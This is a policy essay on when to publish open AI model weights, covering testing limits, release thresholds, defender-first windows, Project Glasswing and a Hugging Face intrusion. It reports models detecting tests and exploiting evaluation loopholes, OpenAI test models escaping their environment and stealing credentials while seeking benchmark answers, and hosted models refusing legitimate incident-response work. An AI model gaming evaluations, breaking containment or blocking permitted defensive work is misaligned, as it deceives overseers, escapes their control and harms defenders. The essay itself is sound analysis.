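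The result makes it hard to believe that developers in general know what their weights can be used to do when they publish them. The 36 families were not necessarily dangerous, however. Many open models are too weak to need elaborate tests, and developers may have run tests that they did not publish.

In the tests Tse and colleagues consider suitable, testers would have full access to the weights and would try the whole range of changes a user could make, since a safeguard that survives one change may fail against another. Developers would also retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, design, tools or form of release. On this view, a developer that has tested a hosted model can't rely on those results when it decides to publish the weights.

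### What a passed test cannot show

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He did not expect any amount of investment to change this soon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, which quotes him, also reports that in the same month, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

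Testing a model before release is difficult partly because the tools and training data available to users keep improving after the weights are published. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the software and training data of mid-2025. Someone who downloaded it then can now use it with better tools for planning long tasks, or train it on data that did not exist at the time. A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin below the test result that would block a release, but it has to guess how large the margin should be. Repeating the worst-case test every few months would at least show defenders when an old model has become more dangerous.

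A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a low score may not reflect a lack of ability. Worst-case training might reduce this problem because it rewards the model directly for doing well on dangerous tasks, but it doesn't guarantee a fix. Testers also need to look at how a model failed, as well as how often. Wallace and colleagues did some of this when they traced gpt-oss's hacking failures to poor time management and trouble with tools.

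Testers look only for the dangers they have thought of. Hacking, the main concern about GLM-5.3, was not among the fears that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss thoroughly in biology and hacking, but they accept that the model may have unintended effects in areas they did not measure. Outside testers with different backgrounds can check for more dangers before a release if the developer lets them choose what to test. METR could suggest additional tests for gpt-oss, but only if they concerned catastrophic risks and could be done in the 14 business days available.

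## Where should the thresholds lie, and in what units?

OpenAI tested gpt-oss thoroughly before publishing it, but never revealed what result would have made it withhold the weights. A threshold is a level of capability, computation or expected harm, set in advance, at which a different rule for release applies. Governments and developers have discussed many thresholds, but Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was still unclear which ones would be appropriate.

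### Review or refusal

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer may have to examine it more closely or keep the weights private. These consequences are very different, so they call for thresholds in different places.

Suppose developers want to publish 200 models in a year, and three of them are dangerous. A low threshold catches 40 models, including all three. If each model over the threshold must undergo a $200,000 review, reviewing the 37 harmless ones costs $7.4 million and delays their release by a few weeks. If models over the threshold are banned from release, the public never gets those 37. A threshold for review can therefore be low and crude, provided it misses very few dangerous models, but a prohibition needs good evidence about the particular model.

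Many published thresholds are not meant to stop a release by themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls its threshold a tripwire and warns against using it alone to decide on releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also accepts that some thresholds should lead to stronger precautions rather than a halt. But a few months later, the same researchers argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) that models were approaching the limits companies had set, and that somebody had to learn to refuse releases.

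A review with no deadline can become an unintended ban if the developer may not publish until it ends.

### Five units

| Unit | What it predicts | How people can check or game it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | General ability, roughly, among models of the same period | Developers can calculate it early; more efficient training gets round it | Quickly, as methods improve |
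| Measured capability | Success at tasks resembling the dangerous one | Outsiders can repeat a test; its budget and software change the score | Models outgrow tests within months or years |
| Distance from the closed frontier | How long similar abilities have existed elsewhere | Testers can compare public models, but not secret ones | The permitted ability rises with the frontier |
| Number of users | How widely accidents and shared faults will spread | Hosts can count accounts; nobody can count users of downloaded copies | It can change at any time after release |
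| Expected harm | The damage a release would add | Much depends on estimates that an interested party can shade | Each change in attacks or defences calls for a new estimate |

### Training computation

Regulators like to set thresholds in training computation because developers can calculate it before anyone tests the model. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts, the European Union presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

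Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to produce now will take 10²⁵ in about fifteen months, so a fixed compute threshold soon misses models it was meant to catch.

Evidence from December 2026 suggests this has already happened. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the computation behind its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most would therefore not have triggered even the old American reporting requirement. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure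 includes the later stages of training and called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Another user replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". That is a fair point, but a threshold that covers only the strongest models of one leading developer will probably miss many capable open models.

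Training computation is also a poor measure of what a model learned. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but further training more than doubled its score on ExploitBench. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computation only as an initial filter, since some harmless models take a lot of it to train and some harmful ones take little.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different early measure, pretraining loss, which scores how well a raw model predicts text before its later training. Loss falls when methods improve, even if computation stays the same, so it would not go out of date in the same way. Pachocki suggested that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the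 frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would therefore have treated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alike. The proposal is also about how fast laboratories should advance, not what they may publish.

### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do is more direct, but the developer has to specify the test closely. Anterola and colleagues propose that extra safeguards apply once a model can complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model managed it before 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six. Anterola and colleagues prefer this threshold to, say, a 5% success rate because whether a model has ever completed the attack is harder to dispute than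 any particular percentage.

Even so, ten runs don't establish much, because two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A model that fails all ten might succeed on an eleventh, or with a larger token budget. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model could complete this network with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer who wanted to stay below the threshold could therefore stop the test early. To prevent this, Anterola and colleagues would set the budget at 100 million tokens and fix the number of runs and the software in advance. For open weights, 100 million may be too low, because an attacker can keep a downloaded model running for as long as they can pay for the chips.

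Companies also base their thresholds on different things. OpenAI's "High" level for hacking depends on what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it would add. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no hacking threshold. So in April GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's threshold and triggered formal safeguards, while Mythos Preview, which was better at hacking in this test, had no hacking threshold to cross. Anthropic restricted Mythos anyway, though its policy didn't require it to.

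Tests become less informative as models improve. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, because models already solve about 93% of it. A threshold based on test scores needs a replacement test ready before the old one stops distinguishing strong models from very strong ones.

### Distance from the frontier, and number of users

A rule could allow any open model that trails the best closed ones by a set period. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a lag of a year or two, so that the world can evaluate and prepare for big risks first. This is sensible if people use the time, but the rule would allow Harrier's release once that period had passed, even if the hospitals had repaired nothing.

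The lag is also hard to measure. NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems in hacking, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open models, led by GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. A rule requiring a lag of at least five months would have allowed GLM-5.3's release under Epoch's estimate but not under NIST's. These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. 机器之心 counts three internal Anthropic models from August to November 2026 that the company had not released, the last well ahead of its best public model. Closed developers could therefore move the threshold for their open rivals by choosing when to release their own models.

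The same number of months can also represent very different amounts of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its general index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. When AI improves quickly, a six-month lag leaves open models further behind in ability, but the level of ability they are allowed to have also rises faster, and defenders have to keep up with it.

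The number of users is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. As Raman and colleagues recount, European law lists a model's reach among the signs of systemic risk, for example whether at least 10,000 business users will have access. Reach matters for accidents, because a fault in a popular model spreads to every product built on it. It matters little for deliberate attacks, because a single gang with access to the model is enough to carry one out. The developer of an open model also can't count its users, only its downloads, and only after deciding to release it. Forecasts of popularity could help decide how carefully to check a model for ordinary faults.

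### Expected harm

Expected harm is the unit closest to what people care about. Anterola and colleagues calculate it for each kind of attack as

*expected harm* = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the differences across all kinds of attack, and multiply the total by a factor for the form of release. That factor is 1 for a public API. It is lower for vetted users and can be higher for open weights.

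In an invented example, gangs without Harrier try to extort money from hospitals 1,000 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $2 million of damage with each success, or $100 million in all. With Harrier on a public API, they make 1,500 attempts and succeed 8% of the time, doing $240 million of damage, so Harrier adds $140 million. If vetting users multiplies that added damage by 0.1, Harrier adds $14 million, and if releasing open weights multiplies it by 1.5, Harrier adds $210 million. A limit of $50 million on added damage would allow Harrier for vetted users and rule out the other two forms of release. A threshold in these units therefore has to name the form of release, because the same model can be above or below it depending on how it is released.

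Real estimates are much less certain. Anterola and colleagues start from about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, a figure that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate that public API access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To bring that below $1 billion, a benchmark they borrow from California law, access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They chose the factors for each form of release themselves, without a source, and present the results as illustrations.

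They also assume that defenders gain nothing from the model. Nearly three-quarters of the estimated harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where defenders already use AI widely. If defence cancelled 75% of that part, the total would fall to about $31 billion, still far above the benchmark. The signatories of the Nvidia letter would reply that a calculation that omits defenders' gains cannot show whether a release does more harm than good. Even ordinary hosted access to the most advanced models fails this test, so the test can't serve as a case against open weights in particular. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biology too thin to set any number.

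*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* argues more generally that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to use. Officials or developers can combine the two by estimating harm to choose the capability at which a rule applies, then testing each model for that capability. A rough estimate is enough to decide which models to examine. Before forbidding a release, they should at least know that the conclusion holds across the plausible range of estimates, including generous estimates of the benefit to defence.

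### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published the most detailed framework for setting thresholds for open weights specifically. In it, Tse and colleagues start with the red lines (unacceptable outcomes) and yellow lines (early warnings of those outcomes) from an earlier framework for all frontier models. They then adjust the margin of safety for open release based on four dimensions.

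The deployment environment is where people will use the model and under what controls. A provider sets the rules for a model it hosts, but nobody can set common rules for all the places a downloaded model may run, such as a hospital, a bank or a criminal's rented server.

The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, such as a malicious user or an operator's mistake. The provider of a hosted model can refuse some people access, whereas publishing the weights gives everyone access at once.

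Enabling capability covers the abilities that make a harmful plan possible. Tse and colleagues pay most attention to bottlenecks, the abilities without which the plan would fail. They judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could fine-tune it to do, and a closed model by how it behaves with the provider's safeguards in place.

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Faster software patching and screening of DNA orders both increase it. Open weights can also increase it by giving defenders better tools.

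The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates. A model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds society's resilience, the amount it can absorb. Open weights make the environment less controlled and the set of possible attackers larger, so an open model crosses the threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Tse and colleagues allow that the capability threshold for open models could rise over time if the community around them gets good at finding threats.

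The result places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified maliciously | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems afterwards |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, admit vetted researchers, limit downloads to approved users, or host the model while evaluating a weight release |
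| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the response falls to hosting platforms, defenders and others.

### Harrier in the framework

Suppose Harrier's developer applies the framework before publishing. The environment is unfavourable, because anyone can run Harrier on rented chips without supervision. As for threat sources, the developer should assume that a more skilled team will remove the refusals and that the gang will have that version. Worst-case testing shows that this version saves the gang three days compared with the best open model already available. Hospitals take six weeks to install an urgent patch.

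The danger clearly exceeds what hospitals can withstand, so Harrier is not green. The developer puts it in the yellow zone and gives it to software companies and hospital security teams. Three months later, they have repaired most of the flaws it can find, and hospitals install patches within a week. Harrier's weights have not changed, but it might now be green.

Tse and colleagues leave much of this to judgement. They give no scale for any of the dimensions and no formula for combining them, and ask for a holistic assessment. One developer might decide that saving the gang three days crosses a red line, and another that it only calls for caution. They expect such disagreement, since people tolerate different amounts of risk.

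It is also unclear whose resilience counts. The hospitals that patch within a week may be in rich countries, while others still take months, and releasing the weights affects them all. Judging Harrier by the average hospital would leave the weakest exposed, but waiting for the slowest hospital in the world could delay release indefinitely.

Another weakness of the yellow zone is that a staged release ending with published weights only postpones the danger unless something improves in the meantime. Tse and colleagues cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example, but do not specify what a developer must find before moving to the last stage. Harrier's developer could set in advance the share of flaws that companies must have repaired and the time hospitals may take to install a patch.

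### Two stricter proposals

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also propose matching the form of release to the model. Most models could stay fully open. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could experiment in a sandbox, where they could use the model without getting the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

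Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Their proposal differs from the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework mainly in the burden of proof. They would open a model only if there were credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. If, as David Krueger told Canadian legislators, current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, this standard, read strictly, would keep every frontier model closed. A more workable version would require the developer to show that particular attacks remain difficult even with a modified model, which testers can check.

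Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose numerical thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They consider a model intolerable if it raises an attacker's chance of success at any stage by at least 25 percentage points. If the test compares people or models with experts, the threshold is halfway between non-expert and expert performance, as long as that is a gain of at least ten points. For example, if non-experts score 20% and experts 60%, the threshold is 40%. They set it well below expert level to leave a margin of safety, particularly for open weights, and advise against counting on safeguards that an attacker can remove.

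The halfway rule might well have stopped the release of gpt-oss, because OpenAI's retrained copy outscored experts on written questions about biological threats. OpenAI relied more on comparisons with other models, which Raman and colleagues consider useful but not sufficient.

Under the 25-point rule, a model that raised a terrorist's chance of success from 1% to 20% would stay below the threshold, despite making success twenty times as likely. For an attack that could kill millions, a much smaller increase should count. Raman and colleagues ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds because evidence is scarce, and they do not offer their figures as final. The figures are more convincing as triggers for a thorough review than as the point at which danger begins.

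They also hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, although regulators may weigh benefits against lesser risks. Tse and colleagues say developers should weigh the added risk of open release against its added benefit. The disagreement matters most for a model like Harrier, whose risk and benefit are both large.

### The cliff

Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, objects that thresholds keep open models behind closed ones. His article *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) looks at American state bills and laws that exempt models built with little money or computation. Just above the limit, he argues, developers face a "regulatory cliff", where they may become liable for what strangers do with their models, without a clear way to comply. An open developer can't monitor its users, so its safest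 course is to publish only models below the limit.

Brooks sees signs of this in developers' own choices. OpenAI approved gpt-oss for release partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, and Meta suggested that it might keep its best future models closed. If every developer does the same, people who want the most capable AI will have to rent it from a few companies. Brooks would permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if strong evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

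A rule can avoid much of the sudden jump in requirements at a threshold if it depends on what people could do with a model, not on whether the weights are open. Every model above a certain capability would go through the same review, and its developer would have to show what people could do with it in the form they will receive. An open model at the frontier could pass if it added little to what attackers can already do, while a closed model could fail if its safeguards were easy to bypass. The rule could also have several thresholds. Anterola and colleagues suggest separate ones for helping with multi-step attacks, finding flaws independently, and breaking into well-defended systems without human help. Crossing the lowest would require the developer to provide a better public test, but would not bar it from publishing the model.

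Brooks accepts a good deal of this. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and document their decision. His demand for confident evidence is reasonable for a prohibition but less so for a review, because the review is how people get the evidence. His August 2025 claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is hard to maintain for hacking now that GLM-5.3 can produce working attacks.

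A rule based on results would still hold open models to a lower level of capability than closed ones. If both face the same limit on expected harm, reviewers can count a closed model's filters and monitoring, which an open model loses on publication. This puts open models at a disadvantage, but it reflects a real difference in risk. Exempting them would create the opposite unfairness, which Özcan and colleagues warn about, where closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones very little. The difference in treatment is fair only if closed developers have to show that their safeguards work, so reviewers should attack a hosted model's safeguards as hard as they attack an open model's refusals, and count only the protection that holds.

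## When does withholding or delaying weights reduce harm?

Keeping weights private reduces harm if it denies attackers a dangerous ability they can't get elsewhere, and if this prevents more harm than defenders suffer from not having the weights. Delaying a release helps if defenders use the time to put protections in place. Commey built these conditions into a mathematical comparison of release policies that calculates the added risk of a release separately for each group that would get the weights.

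### Three groups and four policies

When a developer withholds its weights, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies or organised criminal groups, might steal them, train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use open weights released in another country. Opportunistic attackers have little money or skill and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect software and networks.

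The developer chooses among four policies: keep the model under controlled access, open a defender-first window in which selected defenders get it before the public, publish the weights at once with default safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers will remove the safeguards, but that the safeguards still deter some opportunistic attackers and hinder some legitimate work.

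Under controlled access, each group finds an adequate substitute at some yearly rate *λ*. A rate of 2 means an average wait of six months, and a rate of 0.5 means two years. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task, since a model that finds software flaws may be no good at reconstructing a break-in. When a group has several ways to get a substitute, their rates add up, so blocking one may not slow attackers much.

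### Who gains most from a release?

Suppose the developer withholds the weights. If a group is equally likely to find a substitute in any month, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), and the chance that it has one is 1 − e^(−*λt*). Let *q* be how much the capability increases what the group can do. The group's expected gain by time *t* is then *q* × (1 − e^(−*λt*)). If the developer publishes immediately, the group has the capability for certain, and its gain is *q*. Publication therefore adds the difference:

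*added capability* = *q* × e^(−*λt*)

This number falls as the rate rises. A release adds little for a group that would soon have found a substitute, but nearly the full *q* for a group that would have waited years.

In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year, so they wait five years on average. Defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and wait about eight months. The capability is equally useful to both, so *q* is 1 for each. After one year, the release has added e^(−0.2), or 0.819, for the attackers and e^(−1.5), or 0.223, for the defenders. Attackers gain about 3.7 times as much as defenders, which is a strong argument for withholding.

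The order reverses if attackers wait six months on average (a rate of 2) and defenders two years (a rate of 0.5). Release then adds 0.135 for attackers and 0.607 for defenders, so withholding mainly holds back the defenders it should protect. But the capability may be more useful for attack than for defence. If it is five times as useful to attackers, release adds 0.677 for them, slightly more than the 0.607 for defenders.

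The formula is hard to use as a general argument for openness, because opportunistic attackers hardly search for substitutes at all. Their rate is close to zero, so a release gives them almost the full *q*. A teenager attempting extortion would probably take longer than a hospital to find a substitute for Harrier. Commey therefore weights each group's gain by the harm or protection it produces, and also counts losses that can't be reversed after release. In a simplified version of the calculation, publishing can do better than control once sophisticated attackers find substitutes fast enough. But if opportunistic misuse or irreversible loss is severe enough, control does better however fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

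Public evidence gives a rough idea of how soon substitutes appear. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre at NIST, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That six-month gap fits the British estimate of a four- to seven-month lag in hacking ability. But when the substitute is an open model, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. Commey's calculation leaves this out because it treats the two groups' waits as independent.

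If attackers and defenders get the weights at the same time, whoever can use them first has the advantage. A gang can start the same afternoon, while a hospital may first need approval, hardware and someone who knows how to act on the results. Commey tested delays of up to nine months between publication and effective use. At the central values, immediate release with safeguards did better than a defender-first window only when defenders started using the model effectively before sophisticated attackers did.

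### Defender-first windows

A head start protects people only if defenders have finished their work before attackers get a comparable tool and before the public release. Commey gives the chance that a typical defender manages this as

*P* = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, *λ* is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and *τ* is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders would win the race if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that somebody wins it before the window closes.

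If defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers need three months (*λ* = 4), a one-year window has about an 11.0% chance of success. Keeping the window open forever would raise that only to 11.1%, because attackers would nearly always finish first. If defenders also took three months on average, the chance within a year would be about 50%. A developer in this position would therefore do better to pay for faster repairs than to extend the deadline.

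Very short windows fail for the opposite reason, since hardly anyone finishes in time. With Commey's central values, defenders take about five months on average and attackers just over a year. A two-week window, the length Z.AI announced for GLM-5.3, would then succeed about 9% of the time. Even this figure is probably too high, because the formula allows some defenders to finish on the first day, and real repairs take a minimum amount of time. Of the 2,436 flaws that Z.AI's partners had found, noze counted only 53 as disclosed by 18 August, four days into the window, and the rest as still under embargo. Some embargoed flaws may already have had fixes, but embargoes are usually meant to allow time to make them.

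The longest real test so far is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. It began on 7 April 2026. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building attacks, became downloadable in late August. The defenders' head start over attackers who had no earlier way to use such a model therefore lasted less than five months.

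Partners found flaws much faster than volunteers could repair them. According to Anthropic's 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Organisations that controlled their own code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 in three weeks.

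Later counts look worse, though people disagree about how to read them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 37,966 findings by early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Most of those findings had not yet been checked, so the fix rate among reported flaws was much higher. Two months earlier, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported that fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer, and that Anthropic named human review as the step that limited its pace. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the public record covers only open-source projects and leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports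 that by the end of November, Anthropic could confirm patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, about 12%.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Garrity also found that Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard but listed only 202 in its detailed ledger. Still, every count shows far fewer fixes than discoveries, and a patch protects people only after they install it.

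An unrepaired flaw also becomes more dangerous when a comparable model is published, because attackers may use that model to find it. Garrity identified 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so different searchers sometimes find the same flaws. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days, instead of the usual 90, before it discloses serious flaws. This may speed up repairs by companies with paid staff, but volunteers who already have too many reports may miss the deadline.

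Coverage matters as well as speed. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes it as limited to a few major technology companies. Their repairs protect everyone who uses their products, but they don't fix a hospital's old booking system from a small supplier outside the programme. Commey recommends tying the end of a window to results, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not otherwise install them. A developer that does this must also decide what to do if attackers find a substitute first, because withholding the weights longer may then delay only the remaining defenders and the least capable attackers.

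### Which policy wins most often?

Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so Commey's full comparison varied thirteen of them, including how fast each group finds substitutes, how much opportunistic misuse a release would cause, and how much protection wide participation produces. Commey tested 2,048 combinations, spread evenly across chosen ranges, recorded which policy did the most good, or the least harm, in each, and then repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges.

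| Policy | Share of wins, main ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrow ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the time, less than a quarter of its share with the wide ones. Only the limits Commey chose had changed. The 43.6% is therefore not the probability that open weights with safeguards are the best policy. Calculating that would require knowing how likely each combination is, and this calculation counts them all equally. Many of the wins were also by small margins. In 118 of the 642 combinations where a defender-first window came first, its lead was negligible.

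Within the ranges Commey tested, whether controlled access wins depends more on how many casual criminals a release would equip than on how soon a sophisticated attacker, such as a state agency, would find a substitute. Controlled access won 2.5% of cases in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share fell only from 25.3% in the quarter where sophisticated attackers were slowest to find a substitute to 12.9% in the quarter where they were fastest. The other benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, matter about as much as the speed of sophisticated attackers, or more.

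The main ranges assume that default safeguards always deter between 30% and 85% of opportunistic misuse. The option that wins most often depends on this assumption, which is doubtful. A casual user may well give up when a model refuses, but can also download a copy that someone else has altered, or try the simple tricks that worked on GLM-5.3. If safeguards deter almost nobody, the two kinds of open release become nearly the same, and the case for publishing a model like Harrier depends on the benefits to defenders and other users.

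Commey lists six quantities that the calculation needs and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long defenders take to get one they may legally use, and what it costs them
- how long it takes to turn access to a model into tested, working protection
- how many attackers can act only because of a public release, and how much harm they do
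- how much extra protection wider participation produces, and whether it costs more to turn a capability into protection than into an attack
- how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether sensitive data can stay in-house

There is especially little evidence about attackers who gain new capabilities from open weights. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 is a hosted model, so its record is weak evidence of what people would do with a model they could download. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that some attackers use freely available tools, but they might have succeeded without them.

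Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminal and quasi-state groups stand to gain most from agents they can run in private, because these could help at every stage of breaking into a network and staying there. If so, an equally capable hosted model is a poor substitute, since its provider may catch them. Keeping weights private would then delay attackers for longer than a comparison of test scores suggests.

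### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence that restrictions can also hinder defenders. Between 9 and 13 July, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset caused the company's servers to run the agent's code. The agent then collected passwords and other credentials and used them to move through several internal systems.

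The security team first gave hosted frontier models a log of more than 17,000 actions to reconstruct, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. A filter that sees only the text can't easily tell an attacker from an investigator. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

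The attack is poor evidence for either side of the argument about open weights, because withholding weights from the public did not prevent it and publishing them would not have either. OpenAI's own models, including an unreleased prototype, carried out the attack during a test with reduced safeguards. They escaped their closed test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software and, as Forlini recounts, were searching Hugging Face for the answers to a hacking benchmark.

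The response is better evidence. It shows that a defender can have an account with a leading provider and still be unable to use the model in an emergency, so counting who has access to hosted models overstates how well protected defenders are. It also shows that an open model was good enough for at least one urgent defensive job. But this was a single case, and Commey notes that nobody ran a matched comparison. Nor, Commey notes, did anyone measure how often such refusals happen, how quickly a provider could have lifted them, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the success.

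The incident supports publishing a model like GLM-5.2 more than it supports publishing Harrier. GLM-5.2 was already public and could read the logs, despite being about six months behind the American frontier. A more dangerous model might have read them faster, but GLM-5.2 was adequate for the task. A stronger open model would help defenders more with harder work, such as finding flaws that weaker models miss.

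Hugging Face also had engineers and powerful chips, which many hospitals lack. It advised having a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house before an incident, and added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers can reduce the problem too. By May 2026 Anthropic had a programme that let verified security professionals use its models without certain safeguards. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company merged it with Glasswing into three levels of access. Such access helps people who are approved before an attack begins, but they may still have to send sensitive data to an outside company.

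### When defence takes years

In biology, defenders may need years, as Amodei fears, which makes a head start much harder to use than in software. Suppose protection against a new virus takes five years on average (*μ* = 0.2), and sophisticated attackers need an average of two years to find a substitute for a model that helps make one (*λ* = 0.5). With these invented numbers, a one-year defender-first window would succeed about 14% of the time, and an unlimited one only 29%.

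Wide access probably also helps defenders less in biology than in software. Thousands of organisations maintain their own software, and each knows things about it that outsiders don't, so protection can grow as more of them get a good model. Vaccine development depends on fewer laboratories, and a model developer could identify many of them and give them access without publishing the weights. The developer would miss some, particularly small ones in poorer countries. Still, controlled access excludes a smaller share of the useful work than it would in software, so the case for withholding weights is stronger.

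An attacker who wants to use a virus needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice, and these obstacles remain after a model is released. Withholding one model also achieves less if similarly helpful models are already public, as several were when OpenAI tested gpt-oss. In that case, measures that work whichever model the attacker uses, such as screening DNA orders, may do more good than withholding another model.

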